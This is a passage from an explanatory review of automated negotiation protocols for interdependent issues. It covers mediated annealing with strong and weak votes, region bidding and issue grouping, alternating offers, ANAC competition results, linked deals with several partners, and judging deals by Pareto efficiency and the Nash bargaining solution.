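A selfish party would still choose to hill-climb, whatever the other party does. Against another hill-climber, it gets 0.73 by hill-climbing and 0.51 by annealing. Against an annealer, it gets 0.99 by hill-climbing and 0.84 by annealing. But if both parties reason this way, they get about 0.73 each instead of the 0.84 they would get if both annealed, which is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

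The annealer does badly against a hill-climber because it accepts almost any change while its temperature is high. The hill-climber vetoes every change that lowers its own utility, so the draft drifts towards a peak in the hill-climber's utility. By the time the annealer becomes selective, it can't move the draft back without the hill-climber's consent.

### Why cautious annealers do not solve the problem

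The parties could promise to anneal, but each would gain by breaking the promise. They could also watch each other's votes, since an annealer accepts far more proposals than a hill-climber. Klein and colleagues tested a "tit-for-tat" voter that starts as an annealer and switches to hill-climbing if the other side turns out to be a hill-climber. These results are in units of utility:

| Party's own strategy | Against a hill-climber | Against an annealer | Against tit-for-tat |
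|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Annealing | 180 | 550 | 550 |
| Tit-for-tat | 340 | 550 | 550 |

Tit-for-tat loses less to a hill-climber than plain annealing does, but it still gets less than the 400 it would have got by hill-climbing from the start. Hill-climbing also remains the best reply to an annealer. Tit-for-tat switches too late because the two kinds of voter become clearly distinguishable only after several hundred proposals, while the first 100 settle between 40% and 60% of the final joint value. Klein and colleagues explain that the largest gains come early because the highest peaks in such utilities also tend to be the widest.

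Another option is to start annealing at a lower temperature. With a starting temperature of 3, the annealer no longer lost out to a hill-climber, but joint value was only slightly higher than with two hill-climbers.

### A mediator that anneals

The solution was to have the parties vote as hill-climbers while the mediator did the annealing. The mediator sometimes continues from a contract that one or both parties have rejected, and does so less often as the talks go on, so neither party has to make a risky concession of its own.

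With plain yes-or-no votes, this produced much lower joint values than two annealing parties did. If one party accepts a change and the other rejects it, the mediator cannot tell whether the gain is larger than the loss. Klein and colleagues therefore had the parties mark each vote as strong or weak, and the mediator turned the votes into numbers:

- strong accept: 1
- weak accept: 0
- weak reject: −1
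- strong reject: −2

The mediator adds the two numbers and adopts the change if the total is zero or more. A change therefore passes if both parties accept it, or if one strongly accepts it and the other only weakly rejects it. The mediator adopts changes with negative totals only occasionally, through annealing.

The machine and training example shows how this method can find a package of complements. Suppose the parties will settle the price afterwards, and each votes strongly on a change if it would gain or lose more than 5. With the machine alone, the buyer gains 2 and the seller loses 3, so the buyer votes weak accept, the seller votes weak reject, and the votes total −1. The mediator continues from there only if annealing lets it. If it does, adding the training gives the buyer another 8, and the seller loses another 3. The buyer's strong accept and the seller's weak reject total zero,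 so the mediator adopts the package, which has a joint value of 4. The seller is 6 worse off until the buyer pays, so both need to know that a price will follow.

When the parties could cast strong or weak votes, the final contracts averaged about 99% of the highest joint value, although each party gave the mediator only two bits of information per proposal. Klein and colleagues report that allowing more than two strengths of vote did not improve the result.

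### Exaggerated votes

A party can abuse this system by marking every vote as strong. Its mild preferences then override the other side's weak rejections, and the other side can never override it. In the example, if the seller marked its loss of 3 on the training as a strong reject, the total would fall to −1, which would probably block the package.

Klein and colleagues found that exaggeration recreated the prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other party did, a party got more by exaggerating than by being truthful: 0.93 instead of 0.84 against a truthful party, and 0.81 instead of 0.66 against an exaggerator. But when both exaggerated, each got 0.81, less than the 0.84 each got when both were truthful.

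Limiting the number of strong votes did not help. A low limit removed the information that made the votes useful, and a high limit let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end of the talks and move the contract in its favor. It was also not enough to require that the two parties have the same total number of one-sided wins, which are changes the mediator adopts over the other party's objection.

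The limit worked when it applied throughout the talks. In the tests, neither party could be more than three one-sided wins ahead of the other.

| Votes | Results without the limit | Joint value | Results with the limit | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.84 and 0.84 | 99% | 0.84 and 0.84 | 98% |
| First exaggerates, second truthful | 0.93 and 0.66 | 93% | 0.78 and 0.81 | 92% |
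| Both exaggerate | 0.81 and 0.81 | 92% | 0.79 and 0.79 | 91% |

With the limit, a party scores higher by telling the truth than by exaggerating, whether its opponent is truthful (0.84 versus 0.78) or exaggerates (0.81 versus 0.79). Klein and colleagues compare one-sided wins to tokens that both sides have to spend at about the same rate. A truthful party spends nearly all of its tokens on changes that matter a lot to it, while an exaggerator wastes many on small gains.

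The same pattern held when a party exaggerated at random or only near the end. But the advantage of truthfulness over an exaggerating opponent is just 0.02 in simulations, and Klein and colleagues had no formal proof that truthful voting is always best. The only untruthful strategies they tested were forms of exaggeration, so the results don't cover others, such as rejecting a good change in the hope of a better one.

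The parties also have to trust the mediator, because a mediator that is allowed to ignore votes could ignore one side's votes more often. The limit on one-sided wins reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### The cost in proposals

Annealing needs many more proposals than hill-climbing. Klein and colleagues report that hill-climbers settled on a contract after roughly 100 proposals and annealers after roughly 800. At one minute per vote, 800 proposals would take a person more than 13 hours. Each vote also reveals something about a party's preferences that a competitor could use later.

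The mediator wastes much of this effort because it changes clauses at random, with no information about which changes are sensible. Klein and colleagues suggest that the parties could tell the mediator which issues depend heavily on each other, so that it can work on one cluster of issues at a time. They also expect the search to be harder when three or more issues interact at once, but had not yet tested it on utilities with such interactions.

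### Bidding for regions

Ito and colleagues take a different approach, in which the parties do the searching and the mediator compares what they find. Their protocol can handle any number of parties and uses weighted constraints, which give a value to each region of the deal space. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Each party picks deals at random and calculates what they are worth to it.
2. **Improve.** Starting from each sample, it uses annealing to find a better deal nearby.
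3. **Bid.** If the improved deal is worth more than a set threshold, the party bids for the whole region around it that satisfies the same constraints, and states the region's value.
4. **Match.** The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each party, whose regions overlap. It chooses the combination with the highest total value.

The second step has to be short, because a longer or hotter search would move most of the samples to the same overall peak and leave the party with only one region to bid for. In later tests of the protocol, each party took 200 samples per issue and improved each one for 30 rounds.

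In the example of the factory negotiating an order's size and delivery week, the factory's utility peaks at 9 for 1 to 4 tonnes in weeks 3 or 4, and at 11 for 7 to 10 tonnes in weeks 7 or 8. If its threshold is 7, it bids for both regions. The supplier also makes two bids. It values an order of 1 to 3 tonnes in weeks 1 or 2 at 14 because it has leftover stock to clear, and an order of 5 to 10 tonnes in weeks 6 or 7 at 7 because it has a spare lorry.

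| Deal | Worth to factory | Worth to supplier | Joint value | Do the bids overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 tonnes, week 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | Yes |
| 1–3 tonnes, weeks 1–2 | 6 | 14 | 20 | No |

The mediator finds the large order in week 7, which has a joint value of 18. It misses the small early order, worth 20, because the factory's samples in weeks 1 and 2 have all moved up to the peak in weeks 3 and 4. If the supplier had no spare lorry, no bids would overlap, and the talks would fail even though a good deal existed.

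Ito and colleagues report that their method substantially outperformed earlier ones on large utility functions with many interactions. Its main weakness is how much matching the mediator has to do.

### Too many combinations, too few overlaps

If each of ten parties submits 20 bids, the mediator must search 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations. The protocol therefore limits each party's bids to keep the total to about 6.4 million at most, according to Fujita, Ito and Klein in *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*.

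| Parties | Bids allowed per party |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,530 |
| 3 | 186 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 5 |

Faster computers hardly help. With ten parties, a machine that could check a thousand times as many combinations would raise the limit only from five bids each to about ten. With so few bids, the parties' bids often don't overlap. Fujita and colleagues found that about 40% of negotiations with five parties and seven issues ended without a deal.

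Failures are also more likely when utilities are rugged, meaning that they have many narrow peaks. Each party then bids for small regions, and small regions are less likely to overlap. Marsa-Maestre and co-authors proposed choosing bids by a quality factor that takes account of size as well as value. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation*, tested it in the form

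Q = √(value of the region × number of deals in it)

In the factory's case, the peak worth 11 covers four tonnages and two weeks, or eight deals, so Q is √88 ≈ 9.4. The other peak has a Q of 8.5. The factory's three original constraints all score higher:

- any order in weeks 3 to 8: √(3 × 60) ≈ 13.4
- 7 to 10 tonnes in weeks 7 to 10: √(8 × 16) ≈ 11.3
- 1 to 4 tonnes in weeks 1 to 4: √(6 × 16) ≈ 9.8

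If the factory can submit three bids, it will now bid for these wider regions. The last one overlaps with the supplier's bid for a small early order, so the mediator finds the deal worth 20.

This method had a very low failure rate in tests by Fujita and colleagues, but they argue that it probably creates another prisoner's dilemma. A party that bids only for its most valuable regions will tend to get a better deal, and may not make failure much more likely as long as the others submit wide bids. If every party does this, the bids will again fail to overlap.

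### Grouping the issues

Fujita and colleagues propose reducing failures in a different way, by matching bids on a few issues at a time. Each party sends the mediator a graph showing how strongly each pair of issues is linked in its own utility. The mediator adds up the graphs and divides the issues into a fixed number of groups, keeping as much of the total link strength as possible inside the groups. Each party then makes its bids as before but splits each bid into one piece per group. The mediator finds the best overlap for each group separately and combines the results into one deal.

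Bids are more likely to overlap on a smaller group of issues. Suppose there are nine issues, and two bids have an 80% chance of overlapping on each one, independently of the rest. The chance that they overlap on all nine is 0.8⁹ ≈ 13%, but on a group of three it is 0.8³ ≈ 51%. The mediator can also use a different pair of bids for each group.

The mediator may combine pieces of bids that do not belong together, because each piece has the same stated value as the whole bid. Suppose a buyer bids 10 for a modern couch with a modern chair and 10 for a classic pair, and the mediator puts the couch and the chair in different groups. Each style of couch and each style of chair then has a stated value of 10, so the mediator may choose a mixed pair, which is worth only 2 to the buyer. Splitting a utility graph avoids this error by trying every option on the connecting issues, whereas Fujita and colleagues'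 mediator ignores any link between groups.

Fujita and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each experiment, with ten options per issue and three groups of issues. Every party had ten constraints on single issues, five on pairs, five on sets of three, and so on. In the first two settings, the deals that the original bidding protocol reached were the best. In the third, it failed in all 100 negotiations. Grouping failed about as rarely as the quality factor, and it found better deals when there were many issues.

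They also compared four ways of measuring the strength of a link:

- the number of constraints that involve both issues
- the total number of issues in those constraints
- the total value of those constraints
- the product of the second and third measures

The product worked best, and in one setting it was significantly better than simply counting constraints.

In tests with four parties, more groups meant fewer failures but worse deals, because more links ran between groups. Choosing the number of groups therefore means trading the quality of the deal against the chance of reaching one. The published averages make this choice hard to judge because they leave out failed negotiations. For example, a method that reaches 95% of the highest joint value when it succeeds but fails 40% of the time averages 57% if failed negotiations count as zero. A method that reaches 80% and never fails would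 be much better.

### Letting representatives search

Grouping issues does not solve the problem of too many parties. In the representative-based protocol from Fujita and colleagues, a few parties look for deals on behalf of everyone. These representatives match their bids and propose the results to the other parties, who accept any deal worth more than their reservation value. If ten parties make 20 bids each, the mediator has to check about ten trillion combinations. With three representatives, it checks 8,000 and then asks the other seven parties to accept or reject the results.

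The representatives are the parties willing to reveal the largest share of their utility, measured by how many possible deals are worth more to them than their threshold. A party that lowers its threshold reveals more and has a better chance of shaping the proposals. If no proposal succeeds, the parties that have revealed least must lower their thresholds most in the next round, but none has to go below its reservation value. In simulations, this protocol failed less often than the original bidding protocol, and parties revealed less.

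### Honest bids

The bidding protocols rely on honest bids. A factory that wants the large order can overstate how much that order is worth to it, and the mediator, which adds up the stated values, will favour that deal. In their work on grouping, Fujita and colleagues assume all parties are truthful, but show how payments could in theory make truthfulness the best strategy. They use the economist Theodore Groves's 1973 method, which pays each party the value the others reported for the chosen deal, minus an amount that party cannot influence.

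Each party's final gain equals the joint value minus a fixed amount, so no party can profit by misleading the mediator. Suppose the mediator is choosing between the small early order, worth 6 to the factory and 14 to the supplier, and the large order in week 7, worth 11 to the factory and 7 to the supplier. Before the fixed amount is subtracted, the factory gains 6 + 14 = 20 from the small order and 11 + 7 = 18 from the large one. If the factory claimed that the large order was worth 15 to it, the stated total would rise to 22 and the mediator would choose that order, leaving the factory with 18 instead of 20.

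The proof assumes that the parties have unlimited budgets, know their own utilities completely, and can find their best deals without effort. It also assumes that the mediator chooses the deal with the highest reported joint value. None of these assumptions is realistic for a protocol designed for parties that can only sample their utilities. If the mediator misses the deal with the highest reported joint value, a party may be able to gain by changing its bids to steer the search.

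*Efficient Issue-Grouping Approach for Multi-Issues Negotiation between Exaggerator Agents*, by Fujita, Ito and Klein, combines issue grouping with strong and weak votes, and limits the number of strong votes to discourage exaggeration. Klein and colleagues had found that such a limit did not work by itself in the single-text procedure, so anyone using this version should test it against a party that saves its strong votes until the end.

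### Choosing between votes and bids

| | Votes on one draft | Bids for regions |
|---|---|---|
| What each party reveals | Two bits per proposal, for about 800 proposals | Where its best regions are and what they are worth |
| Number of parties | Two in the tests | Several, but each can make fewer bids as the number grows |
| Links between issues | Pairs only in the tests | Groups of any size |
| Honesty | Exaggeration did not pay in the tests, given a running limit on one-sided wins | Assumed, or in theory secured by payments |
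| Main way it fails | Takes too many proposals | Ends without a deal because no bids overlap |

Voting suits two parties who distrust each other and have software to vote for them. They never have to state what a deal is worth, although an observer could infer a lot about their preferences from 800 votes. More parties could vote on the same draft, but each additional voter makes it harder to find a change that everyone accepts. Klein and colleagues did not test voting with more than two parties.

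Bidding suits groups whose members want to cooperate, such as engineers from different departments designing a product together. It takes fewer rounds, but each bid reveals to the mediator exactly what a party wants most. The parties can use encryption to reduce the risk of exposing their preferences. *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space* (Fujita, 2011) describes protocols that find agreements while hiding every party's values from the other parties and from the mediators.

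The published results do not show which method finds better deals. Klein and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no issues with interactions between pairs, while the bidding tests used fewer issues, more options and larger groups. Both had too many possible deals to check them all, so the researchers measured success against the best deal an annealing program found when it had all the parties' utilities.

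The evidence for both methods also comes from randomly generated utilities. In Klein and colleagues' tests, complements and substitutes were equally common and every clause was linked to every other. A real contract is more likely to have a few strong links and many independent clauses. It may also contain sets of items that are worthless unless complete, which random pair effects are unlikely to produce. Fujita criticises testing protocols only on random utilities and calls for a shared set of test problems based on real negotiations. His own tool generates utilities with one, two or several hills, as well as random ones, but these are still artificial. Parties considering either method could get more relevant evidence by running it on a model of their own utility, paired with several plausible guesses about the other side's.

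## Negotiating without a mediator and across linked deals

Many negotiators have no mediator and must search for a deal through their own offers. When issues interact, how they concede and the order in which they settle issues can determine which deals they consider. The search is harder for a party that needs deals with several partners, because no single offer can cover the whole package.

### Alternating offers

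In the alternating-offers protocol, one party proposes a deal, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or walks away. They take turns until they agree, one of them leaves or the deadline passes.

A party can work out what to offer by reasoning backwards from the deadline. Fatima and colleagues do this for two parties dividing a pie that shrinks by a factor δ after each round. If there is only one round, the party making the offer can keep everything, because a refusal leaves both with nothing. If there are two, the second party could keep the whole shrunken pie in the last round, so the first must offer it δ now and keeps 1 − δ. With n rounds, the first party keeps

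1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + … (n terms)

If δ is one half, its share is 1, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.625 of the pie for one, two, three or four rounds.

This calculation assumes that each party knows what the other wants. Parties who don't know this often start from their own best deal and concede gradually, which Klein and colleagues warn against when issues interact. Suppose the couch and chair also come in a rustic style, the parties have already agreed on the price, and they value the pairs as follows.

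| Couch and chair | Worth to buyer | Worth to seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both modern | 10 | 4 |
| Both rustic | 8 | 8 |
| Both classic | 4 | 10 |
| Any mixed pair | 2 | 2 |

The buyer first asks for the modern pair, and the seller offers the classic one. If they compromise by swapping modern pieces for classic ones, they consider only those two pairs and the mixes of them, never the rustic pair. If each has an alternative worth 5, the rustic pair is the only deal both can accept, so the talks fail. If the buyer had scored deals with a weighted sum in which rustic was the second choice for each piece, small concessions would have led to the rustic pair.

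The buyer can avoid this by lowering a target utility and considering every deal that meets it, however different from the last offer. Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025), in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, give a common rule for the target:

target = minimum + (maximum − minimum)·(1 − t^β)

Here t is the share of the available time that has passed, and β controls how long the party holds out. A buyer with a maximum of 10 and a minimum of 5 can propose the rustic pair once its target falls to 8. That happens after 40% of the time if β is 1, and after about 80% if β is 4.

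### Searching while the clock runs

Nine deals are easy to check one by one, but the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) in 2014 gave negotiating programs far too many to check. *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*, by Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues, describes problems with 10, 30 or 50 issues and ten options each, which allow between 10¹⁰ and 10⁵⁰ deals. The utilities were sums of weighted constraints, but the programs could not see the constraints. They could only look up their own utility for one deal at a time, and each negotiation lasted at most three minutes.

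Ten of the 21 programs entered reached the final. AgentM, which searched by annealing, had the highest average utility (0.755) and the highest average sum of the two parties' utilities. It took into account its own best deal, the best deal its opponent had offered and what its opponent asked for most often. An opponent's offers can thus guide the search towards deals the opponent values, even if its utility stays private.

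DoNA came second on individual utility, with 0.742. It based its strategy mainly on the reservation value and the rate at which a deal lost value over time. But when the organisers ran five leading programs in 21,600 negotiations on 108 new problems, DoNA came last.

| Program | All new problems | 10 issues | 50 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.475 |
| AgentM | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.463 |
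| DoNA | 0.353 | 0.431 | 0.261 |

Gangster used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of promising deals and combines parts of them to make new ones. Aydoğan and colleagues attribute DoNA's fall in the ranking to the change of problems and opponents, so the ranking in one contest is weak evidence about the next. All five programs did worse with 50 issues than with ten. The number of constraints affected Gangster less, and its average stayed between 0.52 and 0.56 whether a utility had one constraint or 100. The contest did not include comparable problems scored by weighted sums, so it does not show how much the interactions themselves lowered the programs' results.

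### One package, parallel talks or one issue after another

Parties with several issues can negotiate them as one package, hold separate talks in parallel or settle one issue after another. Fatima and colleagues compare these three procedures for parties who divide several pies under a deadline. In one of their examples, the first party values the three whole pies at 1, 2 and 3, and the second values them at 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The pies halve in size after each round. The table also extends the example to three rounds.

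| Rounds | Procedure | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | One package | 5.125 | 0.875 |
| Two | Pies 1 and 2 together, pie 3 separately | 3.75 | 0.875 |
| Three | One package | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Three | Pies 1 and 2 together, pie 3 separately | 4.69 | 0.63 |

With two rounds, the second party could refuse the first offer and then take all three half-sized pies, worth 0.875 to it, so the first party has to offer it 0.875 in the first round. In a package deal, the first party can offer all of this from pie 1, where it loses 1 unit of utility for each unit the second party gains, compared with 4 on pie 2 and 12 on pie 3. In separate talks, the first party has to give up half of pie 3, losing 1.5 while the second party gains only 0.125.

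Fatima and colleagues prove that negotiating all the issues together as a package leaves neither party worse off than any other procedure would. With two rounds, only the first party gains from the package, but with three, both do. Settling the issues one after another is worse than holding separate talks in parallel, because the later issues lose value while the parties wait.

Other models, cited by Fatima and colleagues, give different answers. In Bac and Raff's model, settling issues in sequence can be best when one party does not know how much the other loses from delay. Busch and Horstmann found that the parties may disagree about which agenda is best.

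### When the values do not add up

The proof that the package is best relies on utilities that reduce to a weighted sum, as they do even in Fatima and colleagues' interdependent case. The party making an offer can then rank the issues by how much utility it loses for each unit the other side gains, and concede first on the issues where it loses least. With nonlinear utilities, this ratio can change with every concession, so finding the best package becomes a hard search problem and the parties may settle on an inefficient package.

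*An Analysis of Feasible Solutions for Multi-Issue Negotiation Involving Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2009), by the same three researchers, compares negotiating a package deal, using linear approximations of the utilities, with negotiating separate issues in parallel. A computer can find approximate strategies for either procedure in a manageable time. In some cases, parallel talks were better for one party and raised the sum of the two utilities.

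Complements and substitutes affect the choice of procedure in opposite ways. Suppose that the parties in the two running examples split the gain from each deal equally, and that in separate talks they value each item as if they were buying nothing else.

| | Package: buyer, seller | Parallel talks: buyer, seller |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and training | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Two backups | 1.5, 1.5 | −2, 3 |

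For the machine and training, separate talks produce no deal, so both sides should want a package. For the backups, each separate talk ends with a sale at 4.5. The company pays 9 for two services that are worth 7 together, and the seller gains 3. In package talks, the parties would choose one service and gain 1.5 each. The seller therefore does better with parallel talks, as long as the company's negotiators do not share information with each other. If the company settles one service first and then reconsiders the second, it will buy only one.

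Settling complements in sequence can also work if both sides look ahead. Once the factory has the machine, training is worth 8 and costs 3, so splitting the gain equally gives each side 2.5. If both expect this, the machine is worth 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 to the factory, and its effective cost to the seller is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. They can agree on a price of 2.5 for the machine and 5.5 for the training, which gives each side a gain of 2, the same as in a package deal. But the seller has to sell the machine for less than its actual cost of 3, and each side loses 0.5 if the talks about training then fail.

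### Linked deals with different partners

A package offer is possible only if the same parties control all the issues. *Multi-deal Negotiation* (Baarslag, 2024) gives the example of a magazine publisher that needs two litres of yellow ink and one of red, and negotiates privately with suppliers in China, Italy and India. If one supplier cannot deliver the red ink, the publisher has to get it from another, possibly at a higher price.

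Even offers for the same ink interact when the publisher combines them. Baarslag proposes adding the quantities, taking the average price weighted by quantity, and using the later delivery date. Suppose one supplier offers one litre at $20, delivered in two days, and another offers two litres at $14 each, delivered in five days. Together they supply three litres at an average of $16 per litre, and the full amount is available after five days. If the publisher needs all three litres to start printing, it gains nothing by paying extra for the faster delivery.

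ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* (2025) illustrates a sequence of linked deals with Claire, who wants to have dinner with two friends on separate evenings. She phones Ace, then Bo, and does not cancel an evening once she has agreed to it. She cares which evenings she goes out, but not which friend she meets on each.

| Evenings | Worth to Claire |
|---|---|
| Monday only | 0.5 |
| Tuesday only | 0.7 |
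| Wednesday only | 0.4 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 0.9 |
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.3 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.3 |

Tuesday is the best single evening, but it is not part of the best pair. If no dinner is worth zero, Monday and Wednesday are independent, because together they are worth 0.9, the sum of their separate values of 0.5 and 0.4. Pairing Tuesday with Monday is worth 0.9 less than the sum of their separate values, and pairing it with Wednesday is worth 0.8 less. So if Claire agrees to Tuesday with Ace, adding any dinner with Bo makes her worse off.

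Whether she should ask Ace for Monday depends on her chance of getting Wednesday with Bo. If that chance is p, Monday is worth 0.5 + 0.4p on average, because she keeps 0.5 if the second call fails. This is more than Tuesday's 0.7 only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.8 Monday is worth 0.82, and at p = 0.3 it is worth 0.62.

A conditional agreement would be better than either. Suppose Ace is free on both evenings and willing to wait while Claire phones Bo. She can then take Monday and Wednesday if Bo agrees, and Tuesday with Ace if Bo does not. This plan is worth 0.7 + 0.2p, which is at least as good as the other two for any p. Businesses can do something similar by asking for an option or a right to cancel, though the partner may charge for it.

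### Kinds of dependence between deals

*A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) classifies 22 papers in which one party negotiates separately with several others. It first divides them by whether the party needs one deal or several. In nearly half the papers, the party needs only one, such as the cheapest offer for a single item. The talks still affect each other, because a good offer from one partner raises what the party should demand from the others.

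They also distinguish local from global utilities. A utility is local if the party can score each deal separately and then combine the scores. A job hunter who will take the best of several offers has a local utility, equal to the highest of the separate scores. Claire's utility is global because she can't score Tuesday with Ace until she knows what she will agree with Bo. A party with a local utility can use ordinary two-party strategies in each negotiation, but one with a global utility has to coordinate the negotiations.

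Many global utilities include a validity constraint, which makes some combinations of deals worthless:

- A linear constraint limits a total, such as the amount the party spends.
- A nonlinear constraint covers more complicated relations. The survey's example is a fruit salad with a ratio of bananas to pears between 1:1 and 1:2, although two linear limits could express the same rule.
- An alternative constraint is one that the party cannot express as a limit on the issues, such as a requirement to obtain every item in a set.

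Linked negotiations also differ in how adding another deal affects a set's validity. With a fixed budget, a set of purchases that costs too much stays invalid whatever else the party buys, so the party can rule out every larger set that includes it. The survey calls this monotonic invalidity. Under monotonic validity, a set that meets the party's needs still meets them when the party adds more deals, so a buyer who can cancel deals can secure an acceptable set first and then look for improvements.

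About 40% of the protocols in the survey let a party cancel a deal, sometimes for a penalty, and a third require an extra confirmation before a deal becomes binding. Both rules reduce the risk that Claire faces. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag knew of no earlier research on binding deals made one after another with several partners, the problem the 2025 league set.

### The 2025 league

In the league, a "center" program negotiated with several "edge" programs, one after another, by alternating offers. The center's score depended on the combination of its deals, while each edge program's score depended only on its own deal. Every program played both roles, and its final score was the average of its results in each.

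The test problems were modelled on examples such as Claire's dinners. In another example, a buyer wants exactly ten units, and each seller prefers to sell four and can sell at most five. The buyer could aim for 5 and 5, or for 4, 4 and 2, but doesn't know what later sellers will accept. According to ANAC, the last seller is in a stronger position because the buyer has nobody else to turn to.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With three opponents and 100 possible outcomes in each negotiation, there are 100³, or a million. With five opponents and 1,000 outcomes in each, there are 10¹⁵. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes the memory needed to handle so many combinations as the entrants' biggest challenge. Seventeen teams entered, 12 reached the final, and two programs tied for first place.

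| Program | How it treats later deals | Score as center | Score as edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | Estimates what may follow | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | Ignores them | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | Ignores them | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

RUFL builds a tree of the deals it could make now and the results that might follow in each later negotiation. It gives each result a probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the result's expected value to RUFL and T is a temperature. A higher T makes the probabilities more even. RUFL then averages the expected values, weighted by these probabilities. If the tree becomes too large, RUFL stops at a fixed depth and values the deals made so far as if no more would follow.

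Suppose Claire used this rule with T = 0.2 and counted a failed call to Bo as a possible result. After agreeing to Monday with Ace, she could end up with 0.5, 0.3 or 0.9, which the rule averages to 0.83. The average is 0.84 for Wednesday and 0.61 for Tuesday, so she would avoid Tuesday. But the 0.83 for Monday assumes an 84% chance that Bo will then agree to Wednesday, only because Claire would like that result. If Bo is rarely free on Wednesdays, the rule is a bad guide.

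RUFL uses the tree to work out what each deal is worth and a separate method to choose its offers. The league's scores did not fall with time, so RUFL could reject every offer until the last round while asking for deals that suited it. During those rounds, it calculated its own value for each of the opponent's offers and fitted a concession curve to those values. Its last offer was a deal worth about as much to RUFL as the curve predicted the opponent would concede by the deadline.

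SAC Agent values each deal as if the current negotiation were the last. It lowers its demands over time, at a rate set by a model trained with soft actor-critic, a type of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). With Claire's preferences, ignoring the second call would make Tuesday look best.

The tie does not settle whether looking ahead helps. SAC Agent did better than RUFL as the center, the only role in which later deals matter, and RUFL made up the difference as an edge program. Two other programs that estimated the chance of later deals, WAgent and ProbaBot, came fifth and eighth. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since each finalist played the center more than 43,000 times. But the programs also differed in how they conceded, so the results do not isolate the effect of looking ahead. The published scores also combine all the test problems, which could hide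 differences between them. Looking ahead may help on problems like Claire's, where the best first deal rules out the best combination, but add little where each good deal brings the party closer to its goal.

### Evidence from people

People still conduct most real negotiations of this kind themselves. Baarslag reports that 95% of European businesses negotiate their purchases without computer help. The 2025 competition included a pilot in which conference participants negotiated against programs for a prize pool of €1,000. They completed 1,456 negotiations over a trade, dividing survival tools on an island, and dividing groceries. Aydoğan and colleagues do not report how good the deals were or how people handled items that were worth more or less together than separately, so the pilot cannot show whether people look ahead better than programs do.

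People may also lose a lot by settling issues in the wrong order. Most negotiators in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining* were unwilling to change a settled deal, even to improve it. If people are equally reluctant to reopen one issue after settling the next, a poor early choice will usually stand. But the paper's finding comes from a study that did not vary the links between issues.

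Tests of language models do not necessarily fill this gap. The 2026 experiment in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* still uses additive scores, so a model can do well without accounting for interactions between issues.

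## Judging whether the deal is a good one

When a search produces a deal, the parties must decide whether to sign it or keep looking. Analysts often judge a deal by giving each party a weight, adding up the weighted utilities and comparing the total with the highest available. Like a weighted sum over issues, this weighted sum over parties can fail when issues interact.

### Dents in the set of efficient deals

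Suppose firms A and B have to choose a file format and a software package for a shared system. Each firm has its own version of both, and there is also a public version of each. The system is worthless if its format and software do not match.

| Format and software | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both A's | 10 | 1 |
| Both B's | 1 | 10 |
| Both public | 5 | 5 |
| Any mismatch | 0 | 0 |

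The public system is Pareto-efficient, because replacing it with either firm's own system would hurt the other firm. But no weights on the firms give it the highest total. With weights a and b, the three matching systems have totals of 10a + b, a + 10b and 5a + 5b. The first two totals average 5.5a + 5.5b, so at least one of them is always higher than the public system's 5a + 5b.

On a graph of B's utility against A's, the public system lies below the straight line between the other two systems. The interaction between format and software causes this dent. If each component contributed half of its system's value regardless of what it was combined with, A's format with B's software would be worth 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 to each firm, and both would prefer it to the public system.

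Independent issues can also leave dents if they have only a few options, but these dents are small. As the weight shifts from one party to the other, the deal with the highest total changes on one issue at a time, so a dent is never wider than the effect of changing one issue. With interdependent issues, a whole package may have to change at once, and the dent can span the full range of deals.

In one published test, Klein and colleagues compared their contracts with a line of efficient deals, which they estimated by annealing on different weighted sums of the two parties' utilities. Such a line passes over any dents in the true frontier, so a contract some way below the line may still be efficient.

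A more reliable way to find efficient deals is to set a minimum utility for one party and maximize the other's. If A must get at least 4, the best deal for B is the public system. Every efficient deal is the best deal for some minimum, so repeating the search with different minimums can find deals in a dent.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different way to choose a deal in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains,

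(u_A − d_A)·(u_B − d_B)

where u_A and u_B are the parties' utilities from the deal, and d_A and d_B are their utilities from the reference deal. Only deals that leave neither party worse off than the reference deal count. As Nakada and Nakamura (2025) explain, Nash supported the rule with several axioms, or conditions that a good solution should meet.

In the example, the public system has a product of 25 and the other two have products of 10, so the rule picks the public system, which no weighted sum can do. The rule also works without a common unit of utility, because doubling all of A's points doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged.

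The product of the parties' gains can be used to compare deals even if nobody knows the best one. If both parties are already gaining, any change that helps one without hurting the other raises the product. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) builds on the product to evaluate whole sets of solutions in a way meant to favour balanced gains.

Nash assumed that the set of possible outcomes is convex, which means that every weighted average of any two possible outcomes is also possible. This guarantees a unique solution, because if two different outcomes tied for the highest product, the outcome halfway between them would have a higher one.

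With a dent, the guarantee fails. Suppose the three systems had these values instead:

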